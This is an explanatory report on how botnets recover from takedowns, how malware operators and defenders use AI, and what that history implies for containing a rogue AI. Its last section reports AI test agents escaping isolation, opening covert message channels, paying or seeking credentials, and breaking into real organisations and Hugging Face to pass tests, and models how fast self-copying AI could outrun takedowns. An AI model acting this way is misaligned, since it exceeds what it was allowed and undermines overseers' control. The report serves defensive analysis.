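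The permanent records also helped investigators. In 2022, Nozomi recovered three years of Glupteba's announcements, and Taniguchi and Doerr could still follow Pony's operators after losing the ability to interfere. Trend Micro reports that the ClearFake operators recorded victims' IP addresses in their smart contract, which might allow defenders to warn the victims.

Payments can also connect operations that look separate. Magee and colleagues found that the wallets controlling UNC5142's two sets of contracts had received money from the same account, linked to the cryptocurrency exchange OKX. The two sets were also identical when created, so one group very probably ran both. Identifying the group's members is harder because the OKX account handles money for many customers, and an investigator would need the exchange's records to find out who sent these payments.

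## How quickly operators recover from takedowns

Spare domains, peer lists and blockchain names all shorten recovery time, the time from a takedown until the operator can command bots again. Outsiders can rarely measure it, because they often notice a botnet's return only weeks later. Kimwolf is an exception. Several companies were watching it in late 2025, and together they recorded takedowns and repairs only days apart.

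### Null-routing before December

Kimwolf grew out of Aisuru, a botnet of routers, cameras and similar devices whose operators sold attacks that flood a target with traffic. APNIC's *Botnets never die* (2025) reports that the operators had already stopped once, in September 2024 after XLab exposed the botnet, and returned with a new variant in October.

In early October 2025 the operators used the Aisuru botnet to start Kimwolf, which had 800,000 bots by the middle of the month, according to The Hacker News (2026). Lumen, an American network carrier, began null-routing the two botnets' command servers at about the same time and had cut off more than 550 by mid-January, or roughly five a day.

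Lumen (2026) reports that the operators usually reacted to takedowns within hours and sometimes within minutes. They started a replacement server and had the bots download fresh malware from separate machines kept for the purpose. After one null-route in October, they moved a command domain to another address at the same hosting company.

Lumen argues that each loss took up the operators' time, money and attention. That is probably true, and they were annoyed enough to put a profane message to Lumen in their attack traffic. But Lumen also reports in its timeline that repeated null-routing led to faster recovery, and the botnet kept growing. Nobody knows how large it would have become if Lumen had not intervened.

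### Kimwolf in December 2025

The next takedowns were of domain names. XLab's dates give the sequence:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| December 1 | XLab takes over one of the botnet's command domains |
| December 4 | An unidentified party disables another |
| December 6 | XLab captures a new sample of the malware, with six new domains |
| December 10 | Somebody disables a new domain |
| December 11 | XLab captures a sample with yet another domain, but the server behind it is not accepting connections |
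| December 12 | The operators start using an Ethereum name, which no registrar can withdraw |

The operators accompanied the last change with a taunt: "we have 100s of servers keep trying LOL!"

Sources differ on how many takedowns there were. XLab writes that unknown parties took down Kimwolf's domains at least three times, but its timeline dates only two, on December 4 and 10. Unit 42's *Kimwolf v7* (August 2026) counts two in December and cites XLab for them. XLab may have left one undated. Its own takeover can't be the third, since it attributes all three to others.

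### What the address counts measured

After the operators replaced their domains, XLab's daily count fell by 89%, from 1.83 million addresses on December 4 to about 200,000. The lower figure includes only bots still trying a domain the operators had abandoned. Bots with the new malware were contacting other servers, where XLab couldn't see them, so the drop doesn't mean that Kimwolf lost 89% of its bots.

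Even the higher figure counts addresses, not devices, and reassigned addresses inflate it. Cloudflare's *Aisuru botnet* found that 74% of Aisuru's attacking addresses in an early sample were active for two days or less. The figure can also undercount devices, because two infected boxes in the same home usually share one public address.

Counting IP addresses over a longer period exaggerates the number of infected devices more. XLab saw 2.7 million different addresses in three days and eventually 3.66 million, although no single day exceeded 1.83 million. It based its estimate of the number of devices mainly on the busiest day's count.

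The Hacker News reports that nearly a quarter of Infoblox's cloud customers had looked up a domain used by the Kimwolf botnet since October 1. According to Infoblox, such a lookup meant that the operators had scanned the customer's network for vulnerable devices, not necessarily that they had infected any.

### Availability

One way to summarise a series of takedowns is to calculate availability, the share of the time that an operator can command the bots. If U is the working time between takedowns and R is the recovery time, then:

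availability = U / (U + R)

Kimwolf's operators took about two days to recover from each December takedown, and the domains they introduced on December 6 lasted about four days. Their command channel was therefore available roughly two thirds of the time, or 4 / (4 + 2).

This figure is rough and rests on one working period and two recoveries. The dates are whole days, so an error of one day could change it to 50% (three days working, three recovering) or 83% (five and one). December 6 is the day XLab captured the new malware, which the operators may have released earlier. But a new sample does not prove that the botnet is working again, as the closed server on December 11 showed.

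The formula also treats the botnet as either on or off. On December 4, bots that could not reach the disabled domain tried others, so the operators probably kept control of many bots throughout. For that reason alone, the estimate of two thirds is more likely to be too low than too high.

Changing the inputs shows how much depends on recovery time. The six-hour figure below stands in for the "hours" that Lumen reports:

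| Working time (U) | Recovery time (R) | Availability |
|---|---|---|
| 4 days | 2 days | 67% |
| 4 days | 6 hours | 94% |
| 5 hours 20 minutes | 2 days | 10% |
| 40 minutes | 6 hours | 10% |

If an operator recovers in six hours, defenders would have to find and disable each new channel within 40 minutes to keep availability at 10% of the time. Lumen disabled about five servers a day, but the operators had many running at once, so its null-routes rarely cut off the whole botnet.

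A spare channel can also increase the time an operator stays in control. If a botnet has two channels, each available two thirds of the time, and their outages are unrelated, both are down for only one ninth of the time (1/3 × 1/3), so the operator has control for 89% of it. If defenders always cut both together, availability is 67%, the same as with one channel.

What an operator can do with the working time between takedowns depends on the business. Kimwolf's attacks typically lasted a minute or two, according to CyberScoop's *Kimwolf botnet's swift rise to 2M infected devices agitates security researchers*. On December 9, between the two dated takedowns, the botnet took part in an attack of nearly 30 terabits per second, close to the largest on record. Four days of working time were more than enough for that. The interruptions may have done more harm to the operators' other business, renting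 out the bots' internet connections, because those customers expect a connection to stay up.

### Kimwolf in 2026

The operators kept adding fallbacks. In early February 2026, KrebsOnSecurity (2026), a news site run by the journalist Brian Krebs, reported that they had begun relying on I2P, a volunteer-run anonymity network similar to Tor. Their bots had been disrupting I2P for a week.

On February 3, Unit 42 found version 7 of the malware, which connected to a fixed address on Tor if it could not look up its Ethereum name. Two samples listed public gateways for that lookup and one gateway that Unit 42 thinks the operators ran themselves, though it could not confirm who owned the domain. Unit 42 traced 22 servers, all in one range of addresses registered in Saint Petersburg. They all presented the same cryptographic key, so Unit 42 could find every server from any one of them. The operators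 brought the servers into use over about six weeks, starting on December 18. They presumably set up all 22 from one template, which would make replacements quick to produce.

On March 19, American authorities used court warrants to seize domains, virtual servers and other equipment belonging to the botnets Kimwolf and Aisuru and their competitors JackSkid and Mossad. The U.S. Justice Department's *Authorities disrupt world’s largest IoT DDoS botnets responsible for record breaking attacks* (2026) counts more than three million devices across the four botnets. Police in Canada and Germany acted against suspected operators at the same time. Officers searched one suspect's Ottawa home that day and arrested him on May 20, according to KrebsOnSecurity (2026). He faces charges in Canada and the United States.

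Accounts conflict on what happened to Kimwolf afterwards. Lumen's annual report describes it as no longer active. But in May, CyberScoop's *Alleged leader of Kimwolf, a sweeping botnet for cybercriminals, arrested in Canada* reported that court records showed it was operating again. In August, CyberScoop's *Kimwolf botnet rebuilt to survive takedowns, researchers say* reported that version 7 was running months after the seizures, and that it was unclear whether the original group or someone else had made it.

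The August article draws on Unit 42's analysis, but Unit 42 found version 7 six weeks before the seizures, and its record of the 22 servers ends on February 3. The analysis therefore shows what the operators had prepared but not whether it worked. The court records are better evidence of a return, so some form of Kimwolf probably survived or came back. Its recovery time after March is unknown because none of these accounts gives the number of bots it had.

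### Did the seizures reduce attacks?

Cloudflare, which shields websites from floods of traffic, counts the attacks on its network that exceed one terabit per second. Only very large botnets and a few other methods can produce attacks this large, so the count should fall when police disable four of the largest botnets.

| Quarter of 2026 | Attacks above 1 terabit per second |
|---|---|
| January to March | 130 |
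| April to June | 805 |
| July to September | 251 |

Cloudflare (2026) suggests that the 69% fall in the third quarter may reflect the March operation. But the seizures came twelve days before the end of the first quarter, and the count rose more than sixfold in the second. Comparing only those two quarters would suggest that the seizures had made matters worse. Even after the fall, the third-quarter count was nearly twice that of the first quarter.

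Neither comparison isolates the effect of the seizures, because other things changed at the same time. In its report on the first half of the year, Cloudflare (2026) describes a shift from botnet floods towards reflection, which needs far fewer bots. In reflection, an attacker sends small requests to ordinary servers and forges the return address so that their much larger replies go to the victim. In April, police in 21 countries also took down 53 domains used to sell attacks, and Cloudflare connects this operation with a decline in traffic after that month. Wars, elections and sporting events also affect who attacks whom.

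Attack counts are also a poor guide to whether a particular botnet is still operating. Its customers can move to a competitor, so victims may see little difference even after a fully successful takedown. To measure recovery, researchers need to observe the botnet's own bots or servers, as XLab and Lumen did.

### TrickBot and Emotet

TrickBot infected Windows computers to steal bank logins, and its operators later used it to give ransomware gangs access to those computers. Microsoft obtained a court order against its servers in October 2020 and expected the operators to rebuild. The operators tried to add 59 servers within days, and Microsoft and its partners disabled all but one. By October 18, Microsoft and its partners had taken down 120 of the 128 servers they had identified.

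Defenders nearly kept up with TrickBot's operators for a week, but they had not reached all of its infrastructure, and the operators released a new version of the malware in November. TrickBot stayed in use for another 15 months, until its operators shut it down themselves in February 2022. By then they had moved much of their work to newer programs, including BazarLoader.

Emotet, which spread through infected email attachments, was interrupted for much longer. Its operators sold access to infected machines, and TrickBot's operators were among the customers. On January 27, 2021, police forces from eight countries announced that they had taken control of Emotet's servers. They redirected the bots to police machines and used Emotet's update system to send a file that would remove the malware on April 25. American investigators had counted more than 1.6 million infected computers over the preceding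 ten months.

Emotet returned on November 14, 2021, 291 days after its takedown. TrickBot, which had survived its own takedown in 2020, helped rebuild Emotet by installing a new version of Emotet on computers it had already infected.

The availability formula would hide this difference. Emotet had run for more than six years before police acted, so even with a 291-day recovery, its lifetime availability is nearly 90%, well above Kimwolf's two thirds in December. The police did far more damage to Emotet than anyone did to Kimwolf that month, but they struck only once. Availability is useful for comparing periods in which defenders repeatedly attempt takedowns, but recovery time and the number of bots that come back are more informative for a single takedown.

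### StealC and Operation Endgame

Operation Endgame is a series of international police actions, under way since May 2024, against malware that criminals rent to other criminals. Its targets in 2025 included Rhadamanthys, a program that steals passwords. Lumen had been tracking about 300 Rhadamanthys servers on an average day and 535 at the peak in October.

Rhadamanthys owed part of its growth to an earlier takedown. When Microsoft and its partners disrupted Lumma, then the leading password stealer, Lumen saw more activity from Lumma's competitors, and Rhadamanthys soon became the largest. After police disrupted Rhadamanthys, two more competitors surged. One of them, StealC, then led in the number of command servers Lumen detected.

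Defenders acted against StealC in June 2026 and again in November. The need for a second action suggests that the first did not shut it down for good, and means that recovery took at most about five months. The operators may have needed only a few days, or may never have lost control completely. It is too soon to judge the November action.

Recovery is harder to define for password stealers such as Rhadamanthys and StealC because they are products with many customers. A criminal who rented Rhadamanthys could switch to StealC without waiting for the Rhadamanthys operators to rebuild. Password theft might have recovered within weeks even if the police had shut Rhadamanthys down permanently.

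### What makes a takedown last

The clearest difference between short and long interruptions is whether defenders cut every channel at once. In December, bots that lost one Kimwolf domain moved to another, and the operators needed only a new domain to reach the rest. TrickBot's operators still had working servers after Microsoft's action. Police controlled Emotet's whole command system before its operators could react. The 2026 Sality operation also dealt with the peer lists and download servers together, but it is too recent to compare with Emotet's ten-month interruption.

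By this standard, the March seizures may have been incomplete. The Justice Department lists seized domains registered in the United States, virtual servers and other infrastructure, but version 7 could also use an Ethereum name and a Tor address, which domain seizures do not affect. Police could still have disabled the servers behind them, but the department does not say in its announcement whether they did.

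Cleaning the bots prevents an operator from recovering the same machines. Competitors can also take over bots that are not cleaned, as happened with RapperBot, another botnet of household devices. American authorities seized it and arrested its alleged leader in August 2025. Its operators began to lose control of the infected devices, and Aisuru's operators took over those that remained. A Lumen researcher quoted by CyberScoop thinks the seizure allowed both Aisuru and Kimwolf to reach full strength.

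Emotet came back even though police had sent out a file that cleaned the old bots, because its operators obtained new ones from TrickBot. TV boxes are harder to clean than computers, because few owners know that their box is infected and some boxes come with the unwanted software already installed.

Closing the infection route would stop operators from replacing the devices they lose. Kimwolf spread through residential proxy services, which rent out home internet connections so that customers' traffic appears to come from a household. A flaw in many of these services let customers reach other devices in the home whose connection they were renting. Some TV boxes accept commands from anyone on the local network, so the operators could install their malware without a password.

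On January 2, 2026, the security company Synthient disclosed the flaw. This slowed Kimwolf's spread "somewhat", according to KrebsOnSecurity (2026), but it showed other criminals how the method worked, and several botnets copied it. The proxy companies could repair their services, but the vulnerable boxes were still in people's homes. CNCERT and XLab's *Botnet Rising Star* (2026) describes one newer botnet, Dysphoria, with more than 200,000 bots. It descends from JackSkid, which police had seized in March, and its operators have adopted blockchain names too.

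Emotet's route to new victims, email attachments, stayed open throughout because nobody can stop people from opening them. That may help explain why the most thorough of the older takedowns did not last.

Arrests can keep a botnet from returning if police catch enough of the people who could rebuild it. Kelihos returned after two sinkholing operations, but not after police arrested the man who ran it in 2017. TrickBot had a larger staff, and the others carried on after police arrested two of its alleged programmers in 2021, one in Miami and one in South Korea.

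Kimwolf's operators appear to have been a small group, which should make arrests more effective. Investigators found the Ottawa suspect without having to defeat the botnet's command channel. According to an affidavit quoted by CyberScoop, the same internet addresses appeared in records for an account in his real name, chat accounts used to run Kimwolf, and its main server. He had used proxies to hide his location, but not every time. However, police did not arrest him until two months after the seizures, and KrebsOnSecurity's sources described a second prime suspect in Germany. If the court records are right that Kimwolf was running again by May, someone had either rebuilt it before the arrest or never lost control of it.

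## AI used by malware operators and by defenders

An operator recovering from a takedown may need new malware as well as new servers, and AI can now write much of the code. Some malware also sends requests to a language model while it runs. Some attackers use AI agents, which are programs that choose and carry out a series of steps, to help with break-ins. Defenders have begun using AI to analyze how malware works.

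### AI that writes malware

VoidLink, a toolkit for controlling compromised Linux servers, is the best-documented example. It has several kinds of command channel and a control panel for managing infected machines. Check Point Research's *Unveiling VoidLink* (2026) counted 37 add-on modules. Check Point first assumed that a team had spent months on the toolkit.

Check Point Research's *VoidLink* (2026) describes files that the developer had left exposed on a server. They included source code and a detailed plan for three development teams, but an AI coding tool had written the plan, and probably only one person was directing the work. The earliest planning document is dated November 27, 2025, and a test report from December 4 records a working program of more than 88,000 lines. When Check Point gave the same documents to a version of the same tool, the tool began producing similar code.

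Check Point contrasts that one week with the 30 weeks in the plan, but an AI generated that schedule, so it doesn't show how long human programmers would have needed. VoidLink also wasn't entirely new. The developer apparently gave the AI a small existing program to start from, and Cisco's security research arm, Talos, found victims dating back to September 2025, two months before the plan. Talos thinks those victims had version 1.0 and that the leaked documents describe version 2.0. It puts the development time at around two months, which it says would still be hard for a small team without AI.

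Check Point had seen no real VoidLink infections by January 13, 2026. Talos found victims, mainly in the technology sector, with some in finance. The attackers did not seem to use AI in the break-ins. Talos could not rule out that the activity was an authorised security exercise, because VoidLink keeps records that let supervisors audit what its users do.

Other cases have clearer targets. SC Media's *Armored Likho APT leverages AI-generated malware and BusySnake Stealer* (2026) reports Kaspersky's finding that a group attacked government agencies and electricity organisations in Russia, Kazakhstan and Brazil. The group uses AI to vary the program that starts each infection, which makes its campaigns look unrelated. The Hacker News' *Government Linux Servers Targeted With SysGoRAT and Suspected AI-Generated Scripts* (2026) describes another campaign against government servers. Analysts only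 suspect that AI wrote those scripts, as is often the case. They learned how VoidLink's developer had worked only because of the exposed files, so nobody knows how much malware AI has written.

Attackers have also used AI to build command infrastructure. The May edition of Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) reports that APT27, a hacking group linked to China, used Google's Gemini models to speed up development of a program. Google thinks the program was meant to manage a network of relays, including routers and mobile hotspots, that would hide an attack's origin, much as fast-flux relays hide a server. Google saw the group developing the program but does not report its use against victims.

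Malware operators can expose themselves by asking a hosted model for help. According to Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (November 2025), an Iranian state-backed group gave Gemini a script containing an encryption key and the domain of the group's command server. This disclosure helped Google disrupt the group's campaign.

### Malware that queries a model while running

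PROMPTSTEAL was the first malware that Google saw querying a language model in a live operation. APT28, a hacking group backed by the Russian government, used it against Ukraine in 2025. The malware prompts a model on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing and running AI models, to write Windows commands that gather system information and copy documents, so it doesn't carry a fixed set of commands. It runs the model's output without checking it, then sends the results to the attackers' server.

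PROMPTFLUX, which Google also found in June 2025, was only a test. One version prompts Gemini to rewrite the malware's entire source code every hour so that antivirus programs will not recognise it. The samples Google examined had some incomplete features and could not compromise a device or network. PROMPTLOCK, ransomware that uses a model to write its scripts, was a proof of concept.

Google Threat Intelligence Group later examined PROMPTSPY, a backdoor for Android phones that the security company ESET had discovered. It sends Gemini a description of what is on the screen, and Gemini replies with instructions on where to tap or swipe. These four programs get access to a model in different ways:

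| Malware | What it asks the model to do | How it gets access | Use against real victims |
|---|---|---|---|
| PROMPTFLUX | Rewrite the malware's code | A Gemini key built into the malware | None known |
| PROMPTSTEAL | Write commands that collect data | Hugging Face, probably with stolen credentials | Yes, in Ukraine |
| QUIETVAULT | Search the machine for passwords and other secrets | AI tools already installed on the victim's machine | Yes |
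| PROMPTSPY | Operate the phone's screen | Gemini keys that the operator can replace | Google names no victims |

None of the four uses a model to find its command server. They use AI for other work and still need a conventional way to deliver stolen data or receive orders. SesameOp, by contrast, used an AI company's service to carry messages but never queried a model.

### AI that helps run an operation

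Google's May 2026 report describes a suspected China-linked group that used two AI-driven tools, Hexstrike and Strix, against a Japanese technology firm and a cybersecurity platform in East Asia. Hexstrike recorded what it found about the target's systems and used that record to choose which scanning program to run next. Strix looked for vulnerabilities and checked whether they were real. Google does not report whether the group broke into either target.

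Google Threat Intelligence Group's *ARTEX and Friends* (October 2026) offers advice on "machine-speed intrusions" by attackers using AI agents designed for security testing. The group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (November 2026) says attackers are increasingly moving from simple prompts to groups of agents that work autonomously.

AI has also appeared in software for controlling infected machines. The Hacker News' *14 Trojanized npm Packages Drop RedC2 4.0 Linux Backdoor With AI-Assisted C2* (2026) describes tampered code packages in npm, a public code library for programmers. The packages installed a backdoor that let its operators run commands, steal credentials and add other malware. Any programmer who used the packages could have become a victim, but their presence in npm does not show how many did.

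### Revoking access to a hosted model

Malware that cannot work without a hosted AI model needs a service that an identifiable provider runs on its computers. Each request normally carries a key that identifies an account, so if every copy of the malware uses the same key, the provider can cut them all off by revoking it. Google disabled the accounts and other assets behind both PROMPTFLUX and PROMPTSPY.

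How much revoking a model access key disrupts malware depends on what the malware uses the model for. PROMPTSTEAL gets its commands from the model, so without access it would have nothing to run. PROMPTFLUX would lose the ability to disguise itself, but copies already on a machine could keep running. Revoking the key does not take the command server offline.

PROMPTSPY's developers designed the malware to accept new Gemini keys and a new relay server address through its command channel, so a provider that revokes one key may stop the AI features only until the operators send another. If defenders disable the command channel at the same time, the operators cannot use it to send a replacement.

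Stolen access is harder to revoke without disrupting its legitimate user. Google believes PROMPTSTEAL's credentials were stolen. If so, revoking them would also cut off their owner until the owner got new ones. QUIETVAULT uses AI tools that the victim has installed, so there may be no attacker's account to close. Blocking the victim's account would stop the malware's requests but also the victim's own use of the service.

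Attackers can also buy new access to AI services. The National CIO Review's *AI Agents Are Taking Over More of the Cyberattack Workflow* reports Google's finding that underground demand for compromised AI accounts and developer credentials is growing, and that prices more than doubled in 2026. In one intrusion, an attacker used a leaked credential to set up AI services inside the victim's cloud account. Google's May report describes services that register accounts automatically and move from one free trial to the next. Providers therefore face much the same problem with replacement accounts as registrars do with replacement domains.

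A provider can also make the model refuse harmful requests, whichever account sends them. Google used what it learned from PROMPTFLUX to strengthen Gemini and the filters around it. Attackers have sometimes got past refusals by posing as students or as contestants in security competitions.

### Models that attackers run themselves

If an attacker downloads a model and runs it on their own hardware, the provider has no account to close and can't see the requests. The provider would not have received a script like the one that exposed the Iranian group's command server.

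Malware that queries an AI model over the internet must reach the machine the model runs on, which defenders can disconnect or seize like any other server. Running the model on the victim's computer avoids the connection, but large models need a lot of memory and processing power. The model that the PROMPTSTEAL malware queried has 32 billion parameters, the numbers that determine how it responds. Even at half a byte each, they would occupy 16 gigabytes.

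Early in 2026, criminals wanted local models more than they benefited from them. Check Point Research's *AI Threat Landscape Digest January-February 2026* (2026) found forum users looking for models that would not refuse requests or ban their accounts. These users estimated costs of $5,000 to $50,000 and training times of three to twelve months. One seller of attack tools concluded that running a model locally was "more of a burden than something productive". The digest also cites a comparison by the developers of RAPTOR, a legitimate security research tool. They found that leading commercial models consistently wrote attack code that compiled, at about three cents per vulnerability, while local models often wrote broken code.

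This evidence may already understate what local models can do. Two of the models that forum users had installed date from 2023, so their poor results are weak evidence about newer ones. Malware that needs only a few simple commands, as PROMPTSTEAL did, may not need a leading model.

### AI in the June 2026 takedown

On June 24, 2026, Microsoft and Europol announced an action against StealC and Amadey as part of Operation Endgame. Amadey installs other malware, often including StealC. Microsoft's *Scaling cybercrime disruption through innovation and AI* (2026) says the two were linked to more than 140,000 infected computers in the first two weeks of May.

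StealC's developers rent out a program that lets each customer generate their own copies. The copies contain the address of a command server, and investigators have to extract it from many samples. A technical account by Microsoft (2026) describes how its investigators used AI, including the company's Copilot assistant:

- They built an agent to analyse what each part of the malware's code did.
- They had AI write a script that decrypted hidden text and extracted the settings.
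- They used Copilot to find command servers named in the code.
- They wrote software, with Copilot's help, to confirm that those servers were active.

Microsoft says the analysis showed that StealC and Amadey relied on the same infrastructure, although different criminals had developed them. Its lawyers could therefore treat the two as one conspiracy and bring a single case under a US law against organised crime.

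Microsoft used court orders, domain seizures, new registrations and notices to service providers to act against more than 200 command domains and IP addresses; the AI did not shut down any servers itself. *Operation Endgame Takes Down StealC and Amadey Infostealers* (Poireault, 2026) breaks this total down into around 50 domains and nearly 200 active servers. Europol's larger totals of 326 servers and 142 domains, which were reported in *Global Cyber Strike Disrupts SocGholish, Amadey, and StealC Malware Networks* (Albanian Daily News, 2026), also cover a third malware family, SocGholish.

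Microsoft had cut the criminals off from more than 18,000 computers by the time of the announcement. A StealC copy stops running if it can't register with its server, so losing the server also prevents that copy from stealing anything from a newly infected machine. But customers can distribute new copies with a different address, and defenders had to act against StealC again in November.

Investigators also have to check what an AI tells them about malware. Google's November 2025 report describes FRUITSHELL, a program containing text meant to mislead AI-based security tools. Attackers had already used it in real operations.

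### Has AI made either side faster?

Nobody appears to have measured whether AI shortens operators' recovery time. VoidLink is evidence only that AI speeds up programming. Kimwolf's operators often recovered within hours in 2025, but none of the accounts of their recoveries credits AI.

AI would help operators most when they have to change the malware itself. In 2020, Pony's operators took almost two weeks to return with a version that researchers could no longer redirect. An AI coding tool could probably make that change quickly today, but the operators would still have to work out what was wrong and get the new version onto infected machines.

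The evidence for defenders is slightly better. Microsoft says AI reduced parts of its StealC and Amadey analysis from "hours or days into minutes". That is plausible for reading code and writing decryption scripts, but Microsoft sells Copilot and did not publish timings, the number of samples or an error rate. A proper test would give the same malware to analysts with and without AI, time them, and count the server addresses they missed or got wrong.

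Even if AI makes analysis much faster, it might shorten a takedown only slightly. Europol says the June actions took place over two weeks, and defenders also needed court orders and help from other companies. Microsoft has not published how long the operation took from the first sample to the last seizure, or how long a comparable one took without AI.

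## What the history predicts for an AI that adapts to takedowns

So far, AI has been a tool used by malware operators or defenders. A harder case is an AI system that runs outside its developer's control and changes its behaviour when somebody tries to stop it. *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025), a RAND study, defines a rogue AI as one that operates outside human control and in ways that neither its developers nor its users intended. This definition does not require a goal of survival, so an AI that keeps working on a task and finds a way around whatever blocks it could qualify.

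None of the 2026 incidents described below involved an AI that kept itself running through repeated attempts to shut it down. Botnets have a much longer record of takedowns and recoveries, which makes them a useful comparison, though AI differs from malware in several important ways.

### What AI systems did in 2026

In February and March 2026, METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, ran a pilot study of whether AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start rogue deployments, meaning agents that run without the company's permission. The central finding of its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) was that the agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments. Starting one is still much easier than surviving a coordinated takedown on the open internet.

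More direct evidence comes from cybersecurity tests in which Claude models broke into the systems of three real organisations, as Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) disclosed in July. By September, Anthropic had found a fourth incident and published a longer analysis. The models were told they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration gave them access. Each of the seven test runs involved a single copy of a model, which worked for roughly 10 to 34 hours. Anthropic found no coordination between copies, no goals beyond the assigned exercise and no attempts to evade oversight.

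The models reacted differently to signs that their targets were real. An internal research model stopped when it realised this, but it usually continued the attack when Anthropic reran the episode from earlier points. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that 15 real systems installed, and repeatedly described its surroundings as a simulation. In reruns, it stopped only when it had unambiguous evidence that its targets were real. In a simulated version of the exercise built by Anthropic, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for two newer models.

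The misconfiguration can't explain every case. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions that Mythos 5 also took unauthorised actions in a separate test by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, which had deliberately given the model internet access.

An incident at OpenAI involved far more agents and included something close to a takedown and a recovery. OpenAI was testing its models' hacking skills in an environment that was supposed to isolate the agents from the internet and from one another, but some had begun exchanging messages through an internal server that supplied them with software packages. On July 5, after the agents' activity had made the server unavailable, OpenAI took it offline. It brought a rebuilt and more restricted version online the next day and restarted the tests on July 7.

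OpenAI's agents reached the internet just after midnight on July 8, and by that afternoon they had a new message channel. Between July 11 and 13 they broke into part of the model-sharing platform Hugging Face. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 1,200 agents had used the main channel and about 700 had joined the attack. The agents were trying to get a passing score on their test, not to keep themselves running. About a week after the break-in, OpenAI learned that its agents were responsible, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026).

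### Moving to services that are costly to block

Malware operators moved their command channels to social media, spreadsheets and blockchains partly because blocking those services would harm legitimate users. An AI that needed to stay in contact with its copies would have the same reason to choose them.

The OpenAI agents' channel shows how this can happen inside a company. The tests needed the package server to install software, so OpenAI restricted it on July 5 and 6 instead of removing it. The agents then found another way to exchange messages through it. From July 20, OpenAI blocked the test environment's access to the server and then removed the server from that environment. But the server was one of the few tools the agents could reach, and they may have used it for that reason alone, without considering how much trouble blocking it would cause OpenAI.

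This pattern also depends on how much disruption defenders will accept. Few companies would block Google Sheets because one spying tool used it, but they might block it for several hours if an AI were spreading through their network and using Sheets to do it. Popular services would therefore protect a rogue AI less as defenders recognised how dangerous it was.

### What an AI would still depend on

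Every malware channel that defenders have studied closely has depended on someone they could identify, even if that person or company was slow to help. Kimwolf's bots, for example, mostly read its Ethereum name through company-run gateways.

An AI would depend on more than a botnet does. A bot can be a small program on a television box, but a large model needs powerful computers. The AI also needs either a copy of its weights (the model's parameters) or access to a company that hosts them. It needs money too, unless it hijacks the computers or somebody donates them.

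Hosted access is the easiest of these for defenders to remove, because the provider can close the account. The developer also has strong control over a model while no one else has its weights. By July 23, OpenAI had shut down the known workloads running the model family behind most of the Hugging Face attack, and had locked the weights. It found and shut down one more version on July 29. The agents had broken into another company's systems, but their models still depended on computers that OpenAI could switch off.

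If somebody steals the weights, or the developer has published them, locking the original copy won't stop the others. Defenders would then have to work with the companies that rent out computers. A large group of copies would leave invoices, customer accounts and heavy electricity use for investigators to find. A small group would be easier to hide but could do less work. Using hijacked machines would avoid the invoices, but only powerful ones would be useful, and their owners would have reason to investigate if somebody else were using most of the machines' capacity.

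The need for money has already slowed one model. During its incident, Claude Mythos 5 needed a phone number to register an email address. According to Anthropic, it tried to buy a number by using payment credentials and finding cryptocurrency, but failed. It then found a free email service that did not require a number. Identity and payment checks can therefore be an obstacle, but only if the AI has no easier alternative.

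### Recovery in hours instead of days

Kimwolf's operators needed about two days to recover from each December 2025 takedown whose date is known. People had to notice the problem, prepare new malware and distribute it. An AI could diagnose the problem and write the code much faster, and could work without breaks. It would have less control over steps that involve other people's systems, such as opening accounts, passing payment checks, copying very large files and finding computers with spare capacity.

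According to OpenAI's timeline, the tests restarted at some point on July 7 and the agents had their new message channel at 16:01 UTC on July 8, so they took between 16 and 40 hours. That is a little faster than Kimwolf, but nobody had asked the agents to restore the channel, and it is not clear how many were trying. Some also came from a model that OpenAI had trained while the earlier channel existed, which may have made it easier for them to think of creating another.

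The agents moved faster once they had started. More than 50 joined the main channel within a few hours of its first message, according to Wijk and colleagues. Agents gained high-level access to several groups of Hugging Face's machines less than 13 hours after first running their own commands on its systems.

A shorter recovery time would put much more pressure on defenders. If an AI recovered in one hour, defenders would have to strike within two hours of each recovery just to hold its channel's availability at Kimwolf's two thirds, because 2 / (2 + 1) = 67%. The table compares this with Kimwolf and with an imagined takedown that takes 30 days to recover from:

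| Recovery time | Longest the channel can work before the next takedown | Takedowns needed in 90 days |
|---|---|---|
| 2 days (Kimwolf in December 2025) | 4 days | 15 |
| 1 hour | 2 hours | 720 |
| 30 days | 60 days | 1 |

Availability is two thirds in every row, but defenders have to act more often in some rows than in others. No court could consider a separate order every three hours, and few companies could review complaints that quickly.

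Automation would help. OpenAI now aims to notify staff within 30 minutes after concerning activity comes to light. For severe alerts, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they establish within another 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. If both steps took the full time and the agents recovered one hour after each pause, they would still be active half the time.

Defenders would do better to remove something that takes a long time to replace. An AI might replace a blocked address in minutes, because addresses are cheap and plentiful. If it lost its rented computers and the accounts used to pay for them, it would have to find another supplier, pass that supplier's checks and copy its weights again. The 30 days in the table are only an illustration, and nobody has measured how long an AI would need. But defenders can avoid 720 takedowns only by lengthening the recovery, and they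 have the best chance of doing that by targeting shared dependencies.

This works only if the AI can't immediately switch to another supplier. An AI with accounts at several cloud companies could keep operating until all of them acted against it, much like a Kimwolf bot with several gateways to choose from.

### Why a partial takedown would be risky

Partial takedowns of botnets such as Kimwolf and TrickBot have seldom lasted, and an AI could make them even less effective. A surviving bot can't rebuild the botnet without its operator because it can't sign commands, but a surviving AI that holds a copy of its own weights could, in principle, restart all the other copies.

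A simple model shows how the supply of computers affects this. Suppose each copy starts an average of b new copies a day, and defenders then stop a share d of the total. Each day, the number of copies is multiplied by:

(1 + b) × (1 − d)

The number of copies falls only if d, the fraction that defenders stop each day, is greater than b / (1 + b), where b is the copies' daily growth rate. If the copies can double every day, b is 1, and defenders must stop more than half of them daily. If a shortage of computers limits growth to 10% a day, defenders need to stop only a little over 9% a day. These growth rates are invented, and real copies would not multiply so smoothly. Still, the calculation shows why defenders should restrict access to computers while they look for individual copies.

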